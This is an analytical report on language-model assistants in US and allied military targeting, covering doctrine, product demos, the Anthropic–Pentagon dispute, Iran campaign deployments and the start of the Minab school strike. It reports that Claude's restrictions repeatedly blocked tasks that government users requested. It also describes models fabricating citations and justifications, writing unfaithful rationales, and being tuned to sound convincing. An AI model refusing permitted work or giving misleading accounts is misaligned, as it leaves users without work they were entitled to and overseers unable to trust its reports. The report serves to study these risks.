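# Language-model assistants in military targeting: what they write, how far it can be trusted, and how it affects human judgment

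## Targeting work and the tools that write for it

Military targeting is the work of selecting what to attack, setting priorities, and matching each target with a weapon or some other response. Analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and planners all contribute to files that a commander approves or rejects. Software has helped them for years, mostly by marking and scoring objects on maps. Since 2023 armed forces have added language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text on request. These models can summarise reports, rank targets and draft a recommended strike in ordinary sentences. An analyst, a lawyer or the commander then checks or approves the draft. Researchers disagree about whether the fluent draft improves that person's judgment or weakens it.

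### From request to tasking order

US Central Command runs American operations in the Middle East. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes how its staff get from a commander's question to an aircraft's orders:

1. The commander asks for options in a given scenario, such as bombing nuclear sites.
2. The intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. The database also holds "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and the like.
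3. A "weaponeer" matches munitions to targets, for instance a bunker-buster to a buried site.
4. Lawyers review the targets. They set out the consequences of a strike and do not forbid it; in one former commander's words, "the ultimate lawyer is the commander."
5. The plans directorate assembles all this into a war plan.
6. The operations directorate breaks the plan down into air tasking orders, which typically look two days ahead.

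The official manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the same work into a cycle of six phases, which can overlap. In the last phase, staff assess what the strikes achieved, and their findings inform the next round. The manual also distinguishes two checks that outsiders tend to confuse. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the staff have described a target correctly. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validation applies to every candidate on the normal route, but vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet everything. Targets that turn up within the current day's operations go through a faster process, so a reviewer may have days for one file and very little time for another.

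### What the files contain

A target package is the file on a proposed target. It contains the target's identity, location and military purpose, the expected civilian harm, the proposed weapon and legal notes. The American version is an electronic folder. *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on developing targets, prescribes eight sections for it, which run from a heading and summary through supporting materials and weapons analysis to objectives, guidance and notes.

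Much of this folder was prose long before language models existed. Analysts write free-text remarks on why the target matters to the enemy, what distinguishes it from its neighbours, what it does, and what will probably follow if a strike disables it. The last remark must estimate the enemy's recovery time and reaction. The instruction's sample remark says that a facility is important to the oil system "because", and the analyst completes the sentence. Before a target goes on a list, the folder must also give the name and contact details of the person or organisation that developed it, so that a reader with doubts can ask them. A language model used for this job therefore writes text that used to come from an analyst whom readers could contact.

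Some of the most important entries record that something is unknown. Unless an analyst selects a confidence level by hand, the database enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". If no agency raises a concern about civilians, the record states that none was submitted during vetting. A careless summary could easily turn that into a claim that there are no civilians to worry about.

A course of action is one of several plans a commander can choose from to reach an objective. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0*, the manual on joint planning, it should identify costs (including casualties), risks, a timeline, the forces required and the probability of success. The staff develop several, test them in wargames and compare them before the commander approves one. Nearly everything in a course of action is a forecast, such as a 70% chance of success, which makes it harder to check than a target package,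 where a photograph can show, for example, whether a building has a playground.

### How an assistant answers

An assistant is a language model used through a chat window, answering one request at a time. Suppose an analyst asks which air-defence units moved near a certain river in the past two days. The model's training data doesn't include reports that recent, so the software around the model uses retrieval, which means fetching documents from a database and giving them to the model to base its answer on.

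Palantir, whose AIP software competes for military users with products such as Scale AI's Donovan, explains in its public manuals how stored text reaches the model. According to *Retrieval context*, a search can run automatically on every new message. The usual kind, semantic search, turns the request and each stored item into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then passes the model the text of the K items closest to the request, where K is fixed in advance. The model generates its answer piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it.

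If the search passes only the five top-ranked reports to the model, and the one report that contradicts them ranks sixth, the model writes its answer without that report, and the answer reads just as smoothly. Palantir's *Ontology-augmented generation* tells builders to check the search first when a tool gives poor answers, because it has often failed to surface the most relevant material. When the search returns database records, the software also passes on only the fields it can print as text, which leaves out attached media. A model that writes about a satellite image from such a record is therefore working from somebody's description of the image.

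Answers usually come with citations, which also need checking. Palantir's *Citations* explains that the model itself must write each citation in a set format, which the interface then turns into a link. A working link therefore shows only that the model produced a valid identifier, not that the document supports the sentence. Source fabrication includes both citing a report that does not exist and citing a real one for something it does not say. A link to a PDF opens on the first page unless the model also wrote a page number. The links are a real advantage over a bare score for a reviewer with an hour, but probably less of one for a reviewer with two minutes and a forty-page report.

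An agent is a language model that can call other software and carry out several steps towards a goal. The UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, similarly describes agents as systems that reason through problems, plan, use tools and execute tasks. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* sketches a military case in which an agent reads a fragmentary drone observation, compares it with a partly redacted signals report and a transcript of the commander's intent, and produces one coherent picture. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, notes that once language models arrived, developers began advertising systems that would both analyse battlefield data and act on it. Whether a tool is an agent matters to a reviewer because an agent's final paragraph rests on intermediate steps that the reviewer may never see, and a mistake in the second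 step carries through to the last. Product names don't reliably show which kind of tool is in use. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* now uses the name "Chatbots" for what the company used to call "Agents", and they can write data as well as read it.

### The older parts of the system

Most of the software in these targeting systems is older than chatbots and does not write prose, although public argument often assumes that a chatbot finds the targets. Van Roo notes in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that Maven, the main American targeting system, was working in combat years before its operators added Claude, Anthropic's language model. Maven already had vision models for imagery, programs that pulled names and places out of text, and software for combining data.

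Object detection finds and labels things in images. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes related vision software that can compare two satellite photographs pixel by pixel to find changes. Data fusion joins reports from different sensors into one record. In The Economist's example, Maven can match a Telegram message about a missile launcher driving past a house with satellite data on emissions from military radios. Weapon pairing proposes a munition for each target. Separate programs simulate blast and fragments to estimate the chance of destroying the target and the likely harm to civilians. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists these as separate tasks with different degrees of automation, and warns that media focus on targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign risks overlooking other military uses of AI, such as logistics and translation.

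The language model's role is less settled. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says it puts intelligence reports into plain language. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps to coordinate other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Yet the same article quotes a *Washington Post* report that AI tools help to "pick targets", which could cover the detector, the fusion software and the chatbot. Defense One's narrower description seems better supported, since The Economist also reports that Claude does not do tasks such as identifying objects in imagery. But the word "interface" can make the model sound more harmless than it is. A model that summarises the database determines what a hurried reviewer reads first, and its summary restates old errors in the database in clear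 English.

### One detection, shown two ways

Take an invented case. A drone photographs a long vehicle beside a grain depot, and a vision model labels it a missile launcher. On a track display, which shows detected objects as symbols with position, speed and identity, the reviewer sees a red launcher symbol at a set of coordinates with the score 0.82. An assistant connected to the same data might produce this:

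> A launcher of the 3rd Battery, 12th Rocket Regiment, has taken up a firing position beside the Velin grain depot. The battery intends to fire on the river crossing before noon. We recommend a strike with two guided rockets by 09:00. Expected civilian harm is low.

The symbol shows the reviewer where the object is, what the detector labelled it, and that the label is uncertain. If the detector is well calibrated, about 82 of every 100 objects it labels as launchers with a score of 0.82 are launchers. Many detectors are not well calibrated, and nothing on the screen shows this. A European general told The Economist that his side had gone from ten targets a day to 300. If all 300 were based on launcher detections scoring 0.82 from a well-calibrated detector, and nobody checked them further, about 54 would not be launchers. The symbol does not show whose vehicle it is, what it is doing there,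 who works at the depot, or what feature of the image produced the label.

The paragraph supplies most of that, and it gives the reviewer specific claims to challenge. But it leaves out the 0.82, and it doesn't show which sentence comes from the photograph, which from an intercepted message and which the model filled in itself. Suppose there is a 0.82 probability that the vehicle is a launcher, a 0.7 probability that a launcher there belongs to the 3rd Battery, and a 0.6 probability that the battery, if present, means to fire before noon. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.82 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. The full account is therefore less likely to be true than the claim that the vehicle is a launcher, though most readers will find it more convincing than a number on a map.

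That calculation may understate the paragraph's reliability, because the extra detail may come from extra evidence. Analysts routinely check one uncertain source against another. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss gives the example of analysts who have a blurry image, request electronic emissions from the same coordinates, and match them to military radar data. If a radio signal from beside the depot is five times as likely when the vehicle is a launcher as when it is not, the odds that it is a launcher rise from 0.82/0.18 (about 4.6 to 1) to about 23 to 1, a probability of 0.96. A paragraph that reports such a match gives the reviewer information that is missing from the detector's score, but an assistant can write the same confident sentence whether or not the match took place.

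A designer could add detail to either format by attaching the image and the alternatives to the symbol or by making the assistant print a probability and a source after each claim.

### The dispute over prose

The argument over the prose that language models write is much narrower than the debate about their use in war. Almendron's *Why the Military Can't Trust AI* contrasts those who hope for more discriminate uses of force, among them the Global Legal Action Network, with advisers from the International Committee of the Red Cross, who warn that the technology could take life-and-death decisions away from humans. People on either side of the argument over prose can agree that a human should decide.

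Defenders of written rationales, the reasons a model gives for its recommendations, argue that they expose steps that a bare score such as 0.82 conceals. A reviewer can ask how old the intercept is, or what else the vehicle could be, and get an answer in seconds. An early article in War on the Rocks made a related case that language models could help planners ask questions while describing a problem and its possible solutions. Explanation may also counter unwarranted distrust. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who tended to resist a targeting aid more than they deferred to it. Features that explained the aid's output reduced this resistance, which is a benefit only where the aid is right.

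The critics answer that prose can make a recommendation convincing without adding evidence for it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One (2026) that users must be able to critique what AI shows them, so as not to be fooled by a "false presentation of things". In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), Kevin Baker argues that plans always look complete afterwards because of what they have filtered out, a problem that predates AI. Human analysts also write misleadingly complete files, but language models produce more of them, and the reviewer has no author to telephone.

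Part of this disagreement is about whether the stated reasons are true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The second sentence of the invented paragraph is a hallucination if nobody ever intercepted a message about the river crossing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Models still produce them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

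A rationale can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, if it is not faithful, meaning that it does not report the factors that produced the recommendation. Suppose the model ranked the launcher first only because it came first in the retrieved list, then wrote that the river crossing was in danger. Even if the crossing is in danger, a reviewer who confirms this has checked a reason that played no part in the ranking, and has learned nothing about whether to trust the next ranking.

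Overreliance means accepting wrong advice that the reviewer could have rejected. A reviewer whose only imagery is years out of date may have no way to spot the error, and then the fault lies further up the chain. The opposite failure is rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, treats both as risks for military users. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so trust alone is a poor measure of an interface. Suppose that adding written reasons raises reviewers' acceptance of correct recommendations from 80% to 90%, and of wrong ones from 20% to 40%. The reviewers would probably report that the tool had become more useful, even though they would be approving twice as many of the wrong strikes.

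## Product demonstrations and official records of what has been fielded, 2023–2026

In April 2023 Palantir released a video advertising its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). In the video's fictional scenario, an operator finds an enemy tank and prepares an attack on it by typing requests into a chat window. The software was still new. Fortune (2023) reported on 9 May that some customers would get the first version that month. AIP runs other developers' language models in a controlled environment. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* names three open-source models shown in the video. The largest had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Because current models are far more capable, the video is poor evidence about accuracy, though it is better evidence of how Palantir expected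 an operator to work.

### The AIP demonstration, request by request

The operator, who monitors Eastern Europe, first receives an alert. Three human-written summaries of the same short video describe this alert differently. AI News (2023) says that military equipment has amassed in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces, Vice says that an enemy is amassing equipment near friendly forces, and *Battlefield Chat* says that enemies "had moved into friendly territory". Only the last describes an incursion. An assistant that summarises an alert can make the same mistake, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not notice.

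The operator asks for more detail and then types, "What enemy units are in the region?" According to the narration, the operator is using AI to "build out a likely unit formation". Sensors detect vehicles, and the software has to infer the unit by comparing their number and type with records of how the enemy organises its forces. The same dozen tanks could be part of a larger unit or be sitting in a repair yard. AI News reports that every AIP response keeps links to the underlying data, so the operator could open the sightings and count the vehicles. The links presumably don't show how the software inferred a unit from those sightings. The only sign of doubt is the word "likely", which one operator may take to mean 60% and another 95%.

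The next request is for new imagery "at a resolution of one metre or higher". AIP sends an MQ-9 Reaper drone, and the operator identifies a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank. At one metre per pixel, a tank about seven metres long and three and a half wide covers some 25 pixels, which is enough to show a vehicle but hardly enough to tell one tank from another, so the drone's closer view matters. The accounts differ on what the drone contributed. In Vice's account, the operator discovers the tank in the drone's pictures. In *Battlefield Chat*, a detection model has already found it in satellite imagery and the drone confirms it, which would give the operator two observations. In both accounts, the pictures confirm a tank but add no evidence for the guess about the unit.

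The operator then types, "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment." With this wording, the operator treats the inference that the equipment belongs to an enemy unit as fact, without anyone having to assert it. The request also limits the answer to attacks. AIP offers an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, or infantry with Javelin anti-tank missiles, but not continued surveillance. It automatically sends the three options up the chain of command. If the word "likely" from the chat isn't sent with them, the commander will read three plans that describe the equipment as the enemy's, with no sign of doubt.

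The commander picks the infantry, and AIP analyses the ground and draws up a plan with a route to the tank. A soldier could check the route against a map, but its safety depends on where the other enemy units are, which again relies on the earlier guess. Somebody also asks how many Javelins "Team Omega" has. AIP looks this up in a database, so the answer is wrong only if the record is out of date or the software misread the question. Unlike a track display, which keeps scores separate from inventory, the chat window presents this answer in the same form as the guess about the enemy unit, so the reader can't tell from the form alone which is a stock count and which is a conjecture.

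Near the end of the video, the operator asks AIP to assign jammers to "each of the validated high-priority communications targets". In American doctrine, validation is a separate formal step. The commander in the video approves an attack on a tank, but it is unclear who validated the communications targets. An assistant can easily repeat the word "validated" from a request in the order it drafts, and a later reader may take it as a record that validation took place. The last request in AI News's list is for a summary of the operational plan.

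Vice complained that the human in the video does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve its actions, which is a little harsh, since the operator orders fresh pictures before asking for any plan of attack. Vice also complained, with more justification, that Palantir offers "guardrails" without explaining how it will deal with models that make things up. The guardrails restrict which data a model can read and which actions it can take, and they keep a digital record of what operators and the AI did. That record can establish who approved a strike, but it doesn't prevent a mistaken identification. In Palantir's scripted scenario the tank is really there, and the video never shows an operator catching a mistake. It shows how Palantir meant AIP to be used, but not how well a reviewer would catch the model's errors.

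### Donovan

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, was selling a similar tool, called Donovan, at the same time. On 11 May 2023 the company announced that it was deploying the first language model on a classified network, as part of Donovan, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps (Scale AI, 2023). The company promised that Donovan would help staff "understand, plan, and act in minutes instead of weeks".

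Donovan's demonstration begins with an operator asking the assistant to show "out-of-pattern" ships in the Taiwan Strait and then to generate courses of action, according to *Integrated AI*, a commentator's account. The assistant returns three, including a fly-past by a P-3 Orion patrol aircraft and the use of undersea assets. Like "likely" in Palantir's video, "out-of-pattern" expresses an inference. A ship is out of pattern only relative to some record of normal traffic, and a fishing boat avoiding a storm may fit the description. The operator could check the ship's track against that record if the assistant's output identifies it. By asking what to do about these ships, the operator treats an unusual course as a reason to act. The proposed actions are milder than those in Palantir's video, though, and a patrol aircraft's crew can report that the ship was harmless.

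According to Scale's product description, repeated on an Ohio State University page, customers load intelligence reports, satellite imagery and publications into Donovan. Staff then ask questions in a chat window, on a platform that also includes sensor feeds, maps and "model provenance". Donovan then produces a course of action, a summary report or both. Model provenance presumably shows which model generated an answer, but a reviewer of a target package would more often need to know which report a sentence came from.

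Scale also announced that it would keep adjusting Donovan through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This should make Donovan more accurate if analysts check answers before rating them. If they rate on first reading, however, the training rewards answers that merely sound right, and Donovan would become more convincing without becoming more reliable. Scale did not specify in the announcement when users give their ratings.

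### Chatbots for office work

Most military users of language models have used them in tools with no connection to targeting data. In June 2024 the US Air Force opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot named after the military's unclassified network, for tasks such as writing correspondence, summaries and code. The Army built its own chatbot, CamoGPT. Ask Sage, a commercial service founded by a former Air Force software chief, gave Army staff and others access to many companies' models through one interface.

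In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a single portal, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model. On 31 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's product had joined the portal, for unclassified work only, after months of security testing. xAI's Grok arrived the same day, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

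The published user figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, rise steeply, but they don't all measure the same thing. The platform had 80,000 users at its December launch and 1.5 million daily users by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Another report for June also gives 1.5 million Pentagon workers, but doesn't say they used it daily (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The July count was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a senior official reported more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The number of heavy users at about that time was roughly a quarter of that (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

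These numbers have little relevance to arguments about AI and killing, although people sometimes cite them there. A clerk who uses GenAI.mil to draft a report to Congress is using a chat tool that isn't connected to a target database. The portal may still matter indirectly, because the people who later review target packages are forming their habits for working with machine-written text there.

### Language models beside targeting data

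The tools relevant to targeting run on classified networks. In August 2024 Palantir and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's models would run inside Palantir's AIP on Microsoft's classified government clouds (insideHPC, *Palantir and Microsoft Partner on AI for National Security*, 2024). In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced the same for Claude, on systems at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon grade for data classified up to "secret".

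Retrieval can supply a commercial model on such a network with secret information at each request, so the model doesn't need to be trained on it. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf and gets an answer based on a private library of classified reports. Keeping the secrets outside the model makes it fairly easy to replace one company's model with another's.

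CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven. A vision model marks a possible target in a video feed with a yellow box. The user selects it, compares nearby aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result. All of this could work without a language model. Maven's comparison of options is easier to check than the one in the 2023 AIP video, because a second person can recalculate a flying time or a fuel requirement.

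The customer's settings determine how much of the sequence still needs a person. Palantir's representatives told Janes, the defence publisher, in May 2026 that parts of the platform can run automatically up to the point where a human approves the target and the software connects sensor to weapon. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that in trials a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A soldier using a phone will probably read at most a summary of the target folder, and that summary is the part a language model is best suited to write.

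On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. The stated purposes are data synthesis, situational understanding and help with decisions, which could cover anything from logistics to strike planning.

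### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". The following chronology comes from a later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The supply-chain risk label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments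 (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

The dispute was only partly about tools that draft recommendations for a human to approve. Neither prohibition, as reported, rules out a model that writes a target package for a reviewer. The permitted use differs from the forbidden one because a person makes the decision, so the distinction Anthropic defended depends on the reviewer's judgment. If reviewers approve nearly everything the model drafts, a contract that bans autonomous killing but allows assisted killing forbids less than it appears to.

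The government also had practical grievances. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also reports that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. Whatever one thinks of the company's terms, an officer who depends on an assistant during an operation has good reason to dislike unexpected refusals.

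The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split on whether the designations were lawful. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 supply-chain security law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk and had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

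On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), the objection to the September ruling is that the judges relied on a dictionary for key terms, although Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For that reason, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably take this case. The September ruling stands until it does.

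Meanwhile, the Pentagon went ahead with removing Claude. Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok replaced Claude there. The Pentagon had planned to finish the removal by the end of August, but Claude was in so many systems that the work continued into the autumn, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article based on BBC reporting from 5 October.

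Officials and suppliers insist that nothing was lost by replacing Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has a commercial reason for confidence, because AIP depends on outside companies' models and Fortune (2026) had called the dispute a direct operational threat to Palantir. Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster", but he offered no figures on errors, and users could react the same way to a model that was fluent but careless. If the swap had no effect, the models may be interchangeable for this work, or their text may have mattered less to operations than either side in the dispute supposed.

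Reports about Maven from early 2026, when the Iran campaign began, mostly concern Claude. Reviewers using Maven now read text from a different model, which hedges and refuses differently, so lessons about Claude may not apply to it.

### Allied programmes

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. Its announcement the following month listed language models among the system's AI applications and targeting and planning among its uses. NATO said the purchase took only six months from requirement to contract. It did not publish the price or explain which jobs the language models would do.

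In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to link sensors with weapons by 2027. That September, the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on planning and targeting that could be worth up to £750 million over five years. Neither figure is much evidence about the use of machine-written text, because a link between sensors and weapons can consist entirely of detectors and data fusion. France chose a domestic supplier. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris company Mistral AI, which gives the forces access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The models could be used for office work as easily as for intelligence.

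In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been training a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Arabic communications, much of it from Palestinians under occupation. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it.

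American systems, as far as their makers describe them, rely on retrieval, so a reviewer can open the source document. A model trained on millions of intercepted conversations may write, in fluent Arabic or Hebrew, that a man belongs to a certain group because the claim resembles its training data. There may be no particular call for the reviewer to listen to. Builders could add retrieval to such a model, but without it the reviewer would have no source to check the accusation against.

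### Contracts, announcements and use

Official records are a good source for dates and sums but a weak one for how reviewers use the tools. Scale has a five-year, $100 million agreement with the Pentagon. GovCon Wire reports that it will put Scale's tools, including Donovan, on networks up to top secret. The agreement shows that the department wanted the tools, but not how often analysts use them. The same applies to Thunderforge, the Pentagon planning programme in which Scale also takes part.

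The August 2024 announcement shows the limits of press releases as evidence of what has been fielded. According to the announcement, OpenAI's models would soon run on classified clouds in AIP, where Claude was later added. Two years later, Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude. Either Michael was exaggerating or the earlier arrangement never came to much, and nobody could have told which from the press release.

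User counts are better evidence than contracts because they at least show that people logged in. But one official told DefenseScoop that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Such a rule raises user counts whether or not the tool helps. Another official with access to the same portal preferred to pay for Claude at home, where 20 minutes of work replaced four hours on government systems.

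Software of this kind could supply much better evidence than contract notices. If AIP logs what operators and AI do, as Palantir advertised in 2023, an armed force could work out how often its reviewers changed or rejected a draft, how long they had it open, and how many approved drafts later proved wrong, none of which appears in a contract notice.

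## Reports from deployments, including the Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

### Summaries for a Marine unit

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, an American crisis-response force that travels by ship, spent much of 2024 in the Pacific. Its staff used language models on both unclassified and classified systems, largely to summarise text, according to DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*. Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, said the unit received a lot of situation reports and used a model to condense them. Another tool, from the company Vannevar Labs, searched foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarised how the coverage portrayed it. Captain Kristin Enzenauer, a space operations officer, said the commanders received that summary "probably biweekly".

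In both tasks, commanders read a model's text instead of the originals, as a reviewer would with a summarised target folder. Neither task is targeting, but similar mistakes can occur. A reader can catch a wrong statement about a newspaper article by opening the article, but it is much harder to notice an article that the tool missed.

The officers were enthusiastic. Colonel Sean Dynan, who commanded the unit, called its use of AI "the tip of the iceberg" and saw room to use it more in supplying such a force. General Eric Smith, the head of the Marine Corps, had no concerns beyond the security of communications links, because young Marines had grown up with smartphones and were "completely comfortable" with the technology. That comfort probably helps people learn a chat tool quickly, but it has little to do with noticing when a summary has left out an important report.

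The officers quoted by DefenseScoop don't mention any errors, or any check that would have found them. An officer could check the summaries by reading 50 of the original reports and looking for anything important that had been left out. Even if nothing was missing, the true rate of bad summaries could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The officers' remarks are decent evidence that staff find such summaries useful, but almost no evidence about their accuracy.

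### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude at the time, though the Pentagon has since replaced Claude, as Stan reported. Journalists disagree about how much of Maven's work Claude did.

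The largest claim appears in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces hit a little over 1,000 targets that day, so taken literally, this means Claude proposed nearly all of them. But according to Semafor, known fixed sites generally come from target lists that the US has compiled over decades, so many of them were probably on file long before Claude existed. It seems more likely that Maven, with Claude as one component, sorted and recommended targets from the existing lists, and that people retelling the story credited Claude with the whole system's work.

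Semafor reports that Claude had the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents, while Maven suggested and ranked targets. Defense One's similarly narrow account comes from Shashank Joshi of The Economist, so the agreement between those two publications may rest on one journalist's sources. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in target selection. However, Defense One also quotes a Pentagon logistics programmer who said that the department had integrated "a Claude-based system" with many core operational decisions, though a logistics programmer may know little about targeting.

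These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a summary can affect which targets people choose. Suppose Maven lists 1,000 sites and Claude writes two lines about each. If planners pick from the list by reading those lines, Claude has influenced the selection without recommending anything. An American official has also described having a chatbot rank a list of targets, but only as a possibility. The Pentagon has not published the requests that staff typed or the replies they received, which an investigator would need to establish what happened in the campaign.

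### A court statement about Grok

In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited a different model, xAI's Grok. He stated that American forces had used it to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days of the war, C4ISRNET reports, or about one target every three minutes. Stanley called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok's government version had made possible, but did not explain what operators had used it for. Its role could have ranged from drafting target packages to answering questions about fuel. He also did not estimate how many targets the same staff would have handled without it.

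The statement comes from an air pollution lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, brought over 27 gas turbines in Mississippi that power xAI's data centres. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed Stanley's statement in support. Stanley argued that without the power plant xAI would struggle to improve Grok, and that national security would suffer. Given the statement's purpose, Stanley had every reason to make Grok sound important, and the plaintiffs' lawyers called the security concerns "vague".

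The claim still deserves more weight than an anonymous briefing, because a named official made it in a court filing. It also complicates the reports about Claude, since the Pentagon did not order Claude's removal until 6 March and staff therefore seem to have had at least two companies' models available during the opening strikes. Accounts that credit those strikes to Claude or to Grok may each describe a small part of the work.

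Stanley also disclosed that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on the top-secret network every day, or up to six million pages. Language models were therefore doing a lot of work alongside targeting data. But the figure probably includes documents that the software retrieves and feeds to a model, so it doesn't measure how much text the models wrote, or how much of that text a reviewer read before approving a strike.

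### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that there were two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Associated Press, in a reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself. By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and said this was probably an undercount.

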